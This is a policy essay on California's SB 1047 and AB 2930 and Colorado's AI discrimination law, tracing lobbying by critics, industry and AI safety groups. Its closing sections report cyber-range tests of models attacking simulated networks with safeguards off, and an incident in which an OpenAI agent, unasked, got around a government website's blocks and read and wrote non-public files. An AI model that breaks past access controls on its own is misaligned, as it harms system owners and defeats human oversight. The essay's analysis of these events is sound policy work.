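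Few specialists in algorithmic fairness, whose research supported the argument that SB 1047 addressed the wrong harms, seem to have taken a public position on the bill. Gebru, the most prominent of them, does not appear to have published one. What she, Bender, Hanna and Mitchell wrote in 2023 responded to a call for a moratorium and a short statement about extinction, neither of which contained any legal duties, so it should not be read as a verdict on the bill. SB 1047 would have met some of the demands in the "Stochastic Parrots" reply. It would have provided some transparency and accountability, through published protocols, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, but it would have done nothing about exploitative labor practices.

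The clearest comment from these critics came from Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that supports AI regulation. She told ABC News that a California bill left out bias in algorithms that set workers' pay or decide access to health care. The institute's post of her remarks, *What to know about landmark AI regulations proposed in California*, does not give the bill's number, but it is probably SB 1047, because the state's main discrimination bill that year did cover those decisions.

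Myers West noticed the same omission as Lofgren but viewed the bill more favorably. She was pleased that it tried to deal with harms before products reached the market, and she thought states had an important role while Congress was stuck. Hers is only one scholar's view, but it shows that a person could care mainly about present harms and still welcome a bill like this. Accountable Tech (2024), a group better known for campaigning against social media companies, went further and endorsed SB 1047 as a set of common-sense guidelines.

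### Regulating uses instead of models

Narayanan and Kapoor made the critics' more technical argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing who is using it, for what purpose, and what defenses surround it.

Their main example was phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email is usually an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The web page behind the link makes it malicious, and a model that writes the email has no access to that page. To make the model refuse every phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails at all. The useful defenses are email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses, which engineers have been improving for a couple of decades.

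They applied the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model guaranteed never to help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. The hard parts, in their view, were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. They also thought policymakers had settled on 10^26 operations, the number in SB 1047, "rather arbitrarily".

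The idea that safety depends on setting has a long history in engineering. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" safety, which concerns a system in the setting where people use it, from "upstream" safety, which concerns a general model before anyone has chosen a use for it. Engineers judge a self-driving car downstream, on particular roads, at particular speeds and in particular weather. In these terms, Colorado's act was a downstream law and SB 1047 was an upstream one.

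EFF quoted the phishing passage at length in its March letter. The passage makes a good argument about phishing, but the argument is weaker against the final version of SB 1047. Under that version, a phishing campaign would have counted as a critical harm only as part of something enormous, such as a disastrous attack on critical infrastructure. The bill also excluded easily found information, which addresses part of what Narayanan and Kapoor said about pathogens.

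SB 1047 also covered models that commit serious crimes with little human oversight. Such cases involve no malicious user whose intent the model failed to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their essay was mainly about misuse and that its argument applied less strongly to accidents and other failures.

I think Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, is right to argue in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some precautions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the product or its setting, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. In practice, the choice depends on who can still intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested making anyone who hosts a model watch for misuse, which is easier than building refusals into the model because a host can look at hundreds of requests from the same account. But when a developer publishes a model's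 weights, users can run it on their own machines, and there may be no host to watch for misuse. The developer's last chance to prevent misuse is before publication. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for open models, which many of these critics most wanted to protect.

The essay also objects that developers are better off not looking hard for dangerous uses of their own models, and this does expose a weakness in the bill. A developer that looks may find a danger it cannot fix, and would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that could do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted third parties to lead the testing. SB 1047 left the tests to developers and gave them another reason not to look by barring them from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The duty of reasonable care and the annual audit gave them reasons to look, although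 the auditor's job was to check compliance rather than search for dangers.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener on August 8 with Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI. In the letter (Mozilla, 2024), they compared an AI model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a word processor helps with a ransom note barely more than a pen would, while SB 1047 was about models that materially help someone do something very hard. The three organizations were also judging the version of the bill that required "reasonable assurance", which the legislature softened a week later.

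They connected the bill to present harms indirectly, arguing that open models help protect civil and human rights because researchers, regulators and civil society can test them more easily. If fear of liability stopped companies from publishing weights, fairness researchers would have fewer models to examine. That would hinder their work, though it is hard to say how much, since the bill covered only the most expensive models. After the legislature passed the bill, Mozilla asked Newsom in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) to pursue alternatives that addressed "concrete AI risks", without naming any.

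### Industry's use of these arguments

Members of Congress and then a business coalition repeated the open-source developers' argument from the word-processor letter. Mozilla and its partners had complained of outcomes that would be "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify". A week later, the eight House members told Newsom that it was "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights, including privacy, which the earlier letter had also mentioned. Less than a month after the first letter, NetChoice, a technology trade association, joined seven other organizations in a veto request that quoted the House members.

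Business groups used Lofgren's letter in the same way. Within two days, CalChamber (2024), the state's Chamber of Commerce, was repeating her line about hypothetical risks in its campaign against the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited both Lofgren and Khanna when it asked Newsom to veto the bill. Lofgren and Khanna were valuable allies for business groups because a Democratic governor could more easily reject a safety bill if Democrats said it neglected discrimination and workers.

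The coalition letter that NetChoice (2024) published called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" and said the bill's fundamental problem was that "it regulates model development instead of misuse". The signers told Newsom that laws against bad actors could deal with any misuse, and that the legislature was already advancing such bills. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) likewise accused Wiener of "regulating the technology itself", and compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine. SB 1047 required no such guarantee, and a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have been liable for what someone else did with its model.

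In reply to the demand that California regulate uses of AI, a startup founder wrote in the Los Angeles Times (2024) that cyberattacks and the use of bioweapons are already illegal. The bill was meant to add some prevention, which matters more when the harm is so large that punishing the culprit afterward would do little for the victims.

Business groups that said they preferred laws on harmful uses could have supported AB 2930, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It covered automated tools that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. The bill would have required assessments and notices, given people a right to an explanation, and made developers and users hold a tool back until they had reduced any reasonable risk of discrimination. Senate Judiciary Committee staff noted that it shared many provisions with Colorado's law.

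CalChamber and 20 other organizations opposed AB 2930 in April 2024, in a letter available as CCIA's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2024). They wrote that lawmakers should focus on high-risk uses and "not on the technology itself", and CalChamber said the same about SB 1047 in August. But AB 2930 did focus on uses. They objected that it covered too many of them, perhaps even appointment calendars, and that discrimination law already dealt with the problem.

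Google made a similar case against AB 2930. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) quotes the company's argument that if something is illegal without AI, it is illegal with AI. The founder in the *Los Angeles Times* started from the same premise, but he thought existing bans were a reason to add prevention, while Google thought they were a reason not to add a new kind of discrimination claim. Among other things, Google asked for the bill to prohibit "unlawful" instead of "unjustified" treatment. Bauer-Kahan made that change, but Google was still listed as an opponent in July.

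| Organization | SB 1047 | AB 2930 |
|---|---|---|
| CalChamber | Oppose | Oppose (April) |
| TechNet | Oppose | Oppose (April) |
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Oppose (April) |
| Google | Oppose | Oppose (July) |
| Microsoft | Neutral | Support (April) |
| EFF | Support if amended | Oppose (July) |
| ACLU California Action | Not listed | Oppose (July) |
| TechEquity | Support | Support (July) |
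| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | Support (July) |

TechNet's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, so its opposition to both bills carries more weight than a single organization's would. However, a trade group's position may not be shared by every member. Microsoft, by contrast, told KQED that it had taken no position on SB 1047, and it had backed AB 2930 in the spring.

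CalChamber, TechNet and Chamber of Progress do not appear among AB 2930's opponents in July 2024, after Bauer-Kahan had amended it. The amendments may have satisfied them, or they may just not have sent a new letter. The second explanation seems more likely, at least for CalChamber, because in August 2025 it led a coalition against Bauer-Kahan's next attempt, AB 1018. CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025) again objects that the bill reaches beyond high-risk systems.

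The largest business groups argued that SB 1047 neglected present harms, then opposed every version they commented on of the main bill addressing those harms. These positions are consistent, since a group can think that one bill has the wrong target and another is badly drafted. But it is hard to believe that they opposed SB 1047 because it neglected discrimination.

EFF and the ACLU's California lobbying arm also opposed AB 2930, the discrimination bill. Civil-liberties groups sometimes oppose a bill because it would protect people too little, so they did not necessarily share Google's reasons. Still, a legislator who followed EFF's advice would have voted against both SB 1047's safety rules and AB 2930.

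AB 2930, which dealt entirely with systems involved in critical decisions, never reached Newsom. The Senate moved it to the inactive file on August 31, the last day of the session, at the request of Senator Thomas Umberg, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors*. A month later, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored whether a system "involves critical decision-making or the use of sensitive data", as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

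### How Wiener and the sponsors replied

Wiener answered Lofgren on August 11, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He thought she might be judging California's legislature by the standards of Congress, which often combines many proposals on a subject into one package. The legislature usually considers them one at a time, so nobody expects a single bill to solve every part of a problem. He said legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that session and about 30 were still pending. He listed nine that addressed present harms and pointed out that several companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those nine.

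This answers the complaint about omission, but his list was narrower than Lofgren's. Eight of the nine bills on it dealt with deepfakes or other synthetic media, such as sexual images, election advertising and copies of dead performers. Only AB 2930 dealt with discrimination. None dealt with environmental damage or lost jobs, two of the five harms she had named. Bills can also compete for attention even when a legislature votes on them one by one, because reporters and lobbyists have to choose where to spend their time. The Markup observed that none of the dozens of AI bills that year attracted more disdain from the technology industry than Wiener's.

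Wiener also rejected the word "existential". He wrote that, whatever one thought of "Terminator" scenarios, the bill was about tangible threats such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid. According to Lovely, it was opponents who used talk of extinction to distract people from the bill's actual provisions, which polled well. Wiener, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action and Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice all told Lovely that their main concern was catastrophes far short of human extinction.

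The bill's text mostly supports them, though one of its four kinds of critical harm involved a model acting largely on its own. But Lofgren was not the first to link the bill to human extinction. In June the staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had praised it as a framework for oversight in the face of lost control over AI "potentially resulting in human extinction". The staff took that phrase from the end of a list of dangers in the "Right to Warn" letter by AI company employees and left out inequality, which came first on the list. The omission is a small example of the distraction that critics described.

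In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice replied to the eight House members and to Nancy Pelosi, who had also opposed the bill. He accused them of a "false dichotomy" between short-term and long-term risks and asked for a "both/and" approach. He conceded that SB 1047 did nothing about deepfakes or misinformation and agreed that other laws should address them. He said his group was also working on pornographic deepfakes, civil liberties and the use of AI in warfare.

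Some evidence suggests that people on both sides of the supposed divide behaved this way. Bauer-Kahan, the author of AB 2930, told The Markup that she had helped add the whistleblower protections to SB 1047. Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047 and supported AB 2930. The Senate committee's July analysis of AB 2930 does not list SB 1047's other two sponsors, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, or any other AI safety organization among the supporters.

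## Colorado's discrimination law and the near absence of AI safety organizations

In May 2024, about three months before California's AB 2930 stalled on the Senate floor, Colorado enacted a law on the same subject. The AI safety organizations then promoting SB 1047 appear to have had almost no part in it. The groups most concerned about discrimination did not rally to the bill either, which weakens Colorado as evidence that AI safety organizations care about little besides catastrophe. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state labor federation, opposed the bill for most of its time in the legislature, the ACLU of Colorado wanted changes, and only one organization registered a lobbyist in support.

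### Four weeks from introduction to passage

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, introduced SB 24-205 on April 10, 2024. The legislature passed it four weeks later, on May 8, the last day of the session. SB 1047 took nearly seven months to get through California's legislature.

The bill went from a Senate committee hearing to final passage in two weeks, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record. The Senate Judiciary Committee heard witnesses on April 24 and approved the bill 3 to 2. The full Senate passed it 23 to 11 on Friday, May 3. A House committee took testimony the next evening, and the House passed an amended version 41 to 22 on May 8. The Senate accepted the House's changes the same day and passed the final bill 28 to 7.

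The bill's text came out of a group of legislators from several states that began meeting in the summer of 2023 on the initiative of James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, according to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2024). The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, organized the group, which had about 30 members, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. Rodriguez said he had worked with colleagues in Connecticut on shared wording so that each state would not invent its own rules, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. In the week of the first hearing, he rewrote large parts of the bill to keep up with changes to Connecticut's.

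The April version contained two requirements that the act Governor Polis signed left out. Developers of general-purpose AI models would have had to document how they trained and tested them, and to explain the models' abilities and limits to companies building on them. Developers of generative systems would have had to mark images and video as synthetic.

Trade groups had especially attacked the general-purpose section. In written testimony, BSA (2024), which represents software companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce, said the section singled out a kind of technology instead of risky uses, and asked the committee to strike it. Michael Boucher, who runs a small Colorado technology company, similarly complained that the whole bill regulated the means of doing harm and not the harm itself. CalChamber said much the same about SB 1047 that summer. The complaint had some merit against the general-purpose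 section, but the core of Rodriguez's bill already covered uses such as hiring and lending.

Most of the other witnesses at the Senate hearing wanted changes or more time. The governor's technology office and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce suggested that a task force study the subject first. Rodriguez answered that the attorney general's rulemaking would serve the same purpose without delaying the law, and that legislators would have another year to fix any conflicts.

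Before the hearing, Denver7, citing a press release from RXN Group, reported that more than 100 AI businesses, developers and entrepreneurs opposed the bill. Lobbying disclosures list RXN Group as a lobbyist for Google on the same bill, with the position "amending". The businesses may well have been sincere, but their opposition was less spontaneous than it looked.

### The unions and rights groups that wanted a stronger bill

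Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, told the Senate committee that the bill did too little. She said it relied on companies to report their own failures, its definitions were too loose to enforce, and it let developers benefit from a presumption that they had been careful. The Sum & Substance reported that she called self-regulation in the name of innovation "a cloak with a dagger hidden in it".

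She repeated her opposition at the House hearing on May 4. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists 17 witnesses. Eleven wanted amendments, four opposed the bill, one was neutral, and one, from the firm January's Advisory Group, supported it. Two of the four opponents, Forseth and Alejandra Beatty, represented labor. Beatty was from the Boulder Area Labor Council and the Alphabet Workers Union, which organizes workers at Google's parent company. Both labor representatives testified on the same panel as the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, which also opposed the bill.

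Lobbying disclosures show how these positions moved. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, publishes them alongside Colorado General Assembly records. They include nearly 90 clients, most of them companies and trade associations. The labor, consumer and civil-liberties groups on the list are these:

| Group | Registered position on SB 24-205 |
|---|---|
| Colorado AFL-CIO | Opposing from April 12, amending from May 4, monitoring from May 6 |
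| AFT Colorado (teachers) | Opposing from April 13, amending from May 6 |
| Teamsters Local 455 | Opposing from April 12, monitoring from May 8 |
| Locomotive engineers' state board | Opposing from May 3 |
| Colorado Education Association | Monitoring from April 24 |
| ACLU of Colorado | Amending from April 24 |
| Consumer Reports | Supporting from May 1 |
| AARP | Monitoring from May 2 |

Three of the four unions that had opposed the bill softened their positions in its last five days. The House committee adopted two amendments on May 4, which may have met some of their objections. The unions may also have concluded that the bill would pass anyway. The disclosures do not give reasons for these changes or for Consumer Reports' support.

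SEIU California backed SB 1047, which would have affected very few of its members, while Colorado's unions opposed a bill on hiring decisions. Unions probably read a bill on hiring much more closely than one like SB 1047. They also have more to lose from a weak hiring bill, because a legislature that has just passed a law on a subject may not return to it for years, a risk SEIU did not face when it endorsed SB 1047.

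The fullest case that Colorado's bill was too weak came from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group in Washington. In written testimony, CDT first said that the Connecticut working group that helped shape the model for the bill had four members from AI companies and their trade groups, and none from unions, civil-rights groups or other organizations representing workers and consumers. CDT also said that key parts of the bill followed almost word for word model legislation from Workday, which sells hiring software.

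CDT's main legal objection was that the bill applied only to AI that was a "substantial factor" in a decision. Under civil-rights law, a prohibited factor generally may not influence a decision at all, and CDT thought the narrower test would let companies exempt themselves. A vendor could advertise its software as a mere aid to human judgment, and an employer could have a manager approve whatever the software recommended. Both could then claim that the law did not apply and that they did not have to tell applicants about the software, and applicants who did not know about it could hardly challenge that claim.

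Some evidence already supported this worry. New York City's law on AI in hiring covered only tools with a dominant effect on the decision. CDT cited a study by researchers at Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society, which found that few companies were publishing the audits and notices the law required.

CDT did not ask the committee to reject the bill. It offered specific amendments, and a comparison with the enacted law shows which of its aims the legislature met:

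| What CDT asked for in April | The act as signed in May |
|---|---|
| Cover any AI output that could change the decision | Yes |
| Explain adverse decisions and let people correct errors | Largely, with a right to appeal |
| Have independent outsiders assess each system's effects | No |
| Assess other harms, such as lost wages and invasions of privacy | No |
| Give the state's Civil Rights Division a role in enforcement | No |
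| Let consumers and workers sue | No |
| Remove or narrow companies' presumptions and defenses | No, the main ones stayed |

The first two changes matter a great deal to someone whom software has turned down for a job, though CDT was not solely responsible for them. It had pointed to Connecticut's broader definition of "substantial factor", and Rodriguez was already copying revisions from the Connecticut bill. The enforcement provisions moved further from what CDT wanted. In April the bill let district attorneys and the attorney general enforce it, which CDT thought inadequate because both were short of staff. The final act left only the attorney general. BSA had praised the bill for not including a private right to sue, one of the changes CDT most wanted.

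BSA did not get everything it wanted either. It wanted to delete the duty to tell the attorney general when a system had caused discrimination, but the final act kept that duty, with a 90-day deadline. Banks and insurers did better. The act treated an insurer as fully compliant if it was subject to specified state rules on insurers' use of algorithms, and it treated banks similarly if their regulators had adequate guidance. More than a dozen insurers and insurance groups had registered to lobby on the bill.

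The ACLU of Colorado asked for amendments at both hearings. Neither the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) nor Towards Justice, a Denver legal nonprofit that represents workers, appears in the disclosures, the House witness list or the Senate's file of written testimony, though both might have been expected to take part.

### The governor's reservations, and two years of revision

Polis signed the bill on May 17 and wrote to legislators that he did so "with reservations", hoping to further a national conversation. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* quoted his view that the law created "a complex compliance regime", and he wanted legislators to improve it significantly before it took effect in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that he asked industry leaders and others to help "fine tune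 the provisions".

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked Polis for a veto, complaining that the legislature had rushed the bill through without studying its effects. Polis shared some of the business lobby's concerns. He praised the aim of preventing discrimination but worried throughout the letter that the rules could stifle innovation, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The unions and CDT had asked for a stricter law, but the governor was now inviting people to make it easier on companies.

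By June, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had publicly committed to revising the act. A state task force on AI took up the work and reported in February 2025 without agreeing on the most disputed provisions. Industry kept pressing for changes it had failed to get in the spring. In April 2024, BSA had wanted the law limited to decisions about whether a person was eligible for a job, loan or home. BSA (2024) again proposed adding an eligibility test in a marked-up version of the act dated December 2024.

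Rodriguez tried and failed to pass a revision in the spring of 2025. In August, legislators met in special session and settled for delaying the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the April 2026 court order blocking enforcement followed a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI. The replacement, SB 26-189, became law on May 14, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that in July the Trump administration was still attacking the ban on algorithmic discrimination that Colorado had already repealed.

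PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) described the new law as shifting focus from the technology to its real-world results. That description is generous, since the 2024 act already regulated uses of the technology and the new law is narrower.

The attorney general's department then published interim draft rules for applying the new law on October 6, 2026, and held a hearing on October 26. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The department had kept the start date of January 1, 2027, and offered only to concentrate its enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Technology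 and banking groups also asked for more time at the hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

The role of business groups in these two years is easy to trace, but that of unions and civil-rights groups is harder to establish than it is for the spring of 2024, when witness lists and disclosures recorded it. No AI safety organization is known to have taken part in the task force, the delay, the lawsuit or the replacement, but the record of participants is less complete than it is for that spring.

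### Looking for the AI safety organizations

For the original passage, it is possible to be more precise. The lobbying disclosures, the House witness list and the file of written testimony to the Senate committee do not include any of the following:

- the Center for AI Safety or its Action Fund
- Encode Justice
- the Future of Life Institute
- the Center for AI Policy
- Americans for Responsible Innovation
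- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- PauseAI

No organization whose main concern is catastrophic risk was among the nearly 90 lobbying clients or the 17 House witnesses, and none of the seven different submissions in the Senate file came from one.

The only person in that file who discussed SB 1047 opposed Colorado's bill. Logan Cerkovnik, founder of a small generative-AI company called Thumper AI, thought Colorado should follow California in planning a public computing cluster. He noted that the California bill would also create a body of experts to regulate AI, which he preferred to leaving everything to the attorney general. He wanted any special duties for model developers to depend on how much they spent on training, because a threshold in computing operations would soon be out of date. SB 1047's drafters were working on the same problem that spring, and one of the bill's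 sponsors could have given Rodriguez useful advice on it.

An organization can take part without appearing in any of these documents. CDT, for example, is missing from both the lobbying disclosures and the House witness list, yet it wrote the most detailed criticism of the bill from a rights group. The House committee also received written testimony, but the official summary does not list who wrote it. News reports on the Senate hearing identify only some of the speakers. A policy analyst who called Rodriguez's office or commented in a newsletter would not appear in any of these documents either.

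The one possible exception is a group of students, who were the only supporters at the Senate hearing. The Sum & Substance reported that Rodriguez had not realized they were coming, but it did not identify them. They may have been from Encode Justice, but nothing known about them connects them to it, and they could just as easily have come from a class at a nearby university.

As far as public documents show, AI safety organizations were nearly absent from the passage of Colorado's law in 2024, but the evidence is too limited to say that any particular organization took no part.

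### Possible reasons for the absence

Lack of time must have contributed to the near absence of AI safety organizations. The Senate hearing took place two weeks after the bill was introduced. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which has far more lobbyists than any AI safety organization, didn't register until May 7, the day before the final vote.

But lack of time doesn't fully explain the near absence of safety organizations. CDT submitted seven pages of comments within those two weeks, and Consumer Reports registered its support a week before the bill passed. Connecticut's version had been public for longer. Safety organizations were just as absent from the list of supporters for California's AB 2930, though they had months to add their names.

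The organizations were also busy with SB 1047. Colorado's four weeks fell in the middle of that bill's passage through the California Senate, which voted on May 21. A second campaign in another state would have been a lot of extra work for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, which sponsored the bill. This is an inference from the calendar, since neither is known to have given workload as a reason. It also explains less about the other organizations. Eleven AI safety organizations backed SB 1047 by signing a joint letter, and a similar letter to Colorado's legislators would have taken each of them very little time to sign.

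No one seems to have circulated such a letter or recruited allies as SB 1047's sponsors did. Rodriguez had worked mainly with other legislators, and if he was surprised by the only people who came to support his bill, there cannot have been much of a campaign for it. Safety organizations may have stayed out partly because nobody asked them to join. This too is an inference, but it would also explain why so few consumer and civil-rights groups registered in support.

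The organizations' missions may also help explain their near absence. A director whose donors funded work on catastrophic risk might have had to justify spending a month on tenant screening. The missions and some of the grants are public, but no known document shows that a donor discouraged work on discrimination. Charities in the United States can also do only a limited amount of lobbying, which gives them a reason to save it for bills central to their work.

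The general-purpose section of the April bill does not fit this explanation well. It would have required developers to document how they train and test powerful models, which was close to what safety organizations were asking for in California. Yet when trade groups attacked the section, no safety organization appears to have defended it. Perhaps they thought it too weak to defend, since it was meant to inform companies building on a model and not to prevent disasters. It seems more likely that they were not following the bill closely enough to notice.

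There is almost no evidence that AI safety organizations disagreed with the law. None is on record as having testified against it, as the AFL-CIO did for its own reasons, or as having joined the calls for a veto. Some of their staff may have privately doubted that the law would work, or feared that it would turn legislators against AI regulation in general, but that is speculation.

AI safety organizations' missions and their competing work on SB 1047 probably account for most of their absence in Colorado. Different priorities and limited time also best fit the civil-rights groups' silence about SB 1047, so anyone who accepts these reasons as an excuse for the NAACP in California should accept them for the Future of Life Institute in Colorado.

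Encode Justice is harder to excuse in this way, because it began in the bail campaign and later called for a "both/and" approach. Colorado's bill was a chance to take that approach. If the students at the Senate hearing were its members, Encode Justice took that chance before most of the country's civil-rights groups did.

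## Whether the catastrophic harms were speculative

Zoe Lofgren called the harms SB 1047 addressed hypothetical, and the coalition that NetChoice joined called them theoretical. They could have meant that no AI-enabled disaster had happened yet, that no existing model could cause one, or that no model was likely to cause one soon. Nobody disputed the first point, and Encode Justice had itself told the legislature that no public model was yet large enough for the bill to cover. The two sides disagreed about future models and how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts.

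The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) says only that future AI, without proper human control, may help people create weapons of mass destruction. A state can usually regulate a product after it has hurt a few people, but the first AI-built pathogen might kill thousands, so supporters thought that waiting for proof meant waiting for a disaster. A critic could fairly answer that the same reasoning would justify a law against any imaginable danger. To meet that objection, supporters needed evidence that did not depend on a disaster happening first, which in practice meant tests of what models can do.

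### The evidence in mid-2024

The April 2024 version of the bill depended on whether a model had a "hazardous capability", which the California State Senate committee's analysis defined as the ability to enable a catastrophe in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without the model. The test was sensible because attackers already have search engines and textbooks.

The results then available on biological risks favored the critics. Supporters could point to a 2023 exercise at MIT in which chatbots, within an hour, suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students with no scientific training and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. But in January 2024 the RAND Corporation found no significant difference between attack plans written with a language model and those written using only the internet. OpenAI's own study that month found that people using GPT-4 had a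 slight advantage, which was not statistically significant. All three covered only written answers and plans, so none showed whether a beginner could do the laboratory work.

Researchers at the University of Illinois reported in April 2024 that a GPT-4 agent could exploit 87 percent of 15 known software flaws when given a published description of each, and 7 percent without the descriptions. Supporters of the bill could cite the 87 percent figure, and critics could cite the 7 percent figure.

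Famous scientists also took opposite sides on the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Yoshua Bengio thought it "a positive and reasonable step", while the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li expected it to harm smaller developers. Li's objection was economic, and someone could share it while believing the risks were real.

The critics were therefore roughly right about the models of mid-2024. But SB 1047 was written for larger models, and tests of GPT-4 could not show what those models would do.

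### Zero Energy

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed the most since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks, called "cyber ranges", for models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one that imitated a small, weakly defended company. Two OpenAI models have since solved a much harder range called Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026).

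Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the April range, it contained no weakness planted for a model to find. AISI spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zorz (2026) explained in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model started with a connection to the network but no login. Its only instruction was to take control of the research division's Windows computers by recovering a stored form of the administrator's password.

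*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its predecessor's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The successful models formed hypotheses about the network's defenses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

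The test conditions limit what one can conclude about real companies. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) emphasizes that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. The range's computers had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, and a competent security team might have noticed something in 15 hours. AISI had also turned off an important Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, a step that a real attacker would face.

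Other differences probably made the test harder than real life. The simulated network was small and had no real users or old, half-forgotten systems, which intruders often exploit. AISI also thought a larger budget or human guidance could improve the model's results.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, came to a somewhat milder conclusion. It reported that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, and that its use in attacks could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Irregular did not see successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two evaluations may be compatible, since Zero Energy was well defended but had gaps that a fully hardened network would not have.

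OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI said its results support that rating. A model meets one of OpenAI's two tests for the rating if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. This rating of a model's abilities is different from "critical harm" in SB 1047, which refers to harm that has happened to people or property.

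Safeguards reduce the risk from such a model but do not remove it. On OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors users and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Anyone can download open-weight models, and users can strip out their safeguards. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and it later measured a smaller gap. The institute warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in ability. If they do, a test with the safeguards off will fairly represent what a criminal could run at home.

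### The Medicare portal

Zero Energy was a simulation, but an OpenAI agent had already broken into a real government system in June 2026. OpenAI researchers had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

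The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) gives the government's account of what followed. The website repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent got around the blocks, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server. The portal held spending data and other non-sensitive statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence at that point that the breach had affected any individual. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patient records or deleted anything.

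The damage was minor, but nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. Much of the 2024 debate was about criminals misusing a model, and many people thought the most fanciful part of SB 1047 was the idea that a model might commit something like a crime by itself. The Medicare breach was a small, real instance of this. The agent lacked the safeguards usual in OpenAI's public products, so the breach is weaker evidence of the risk from those products than of the risk from models that companies use internally, which SB 1047 would also have restricted.

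### The laboratory trial

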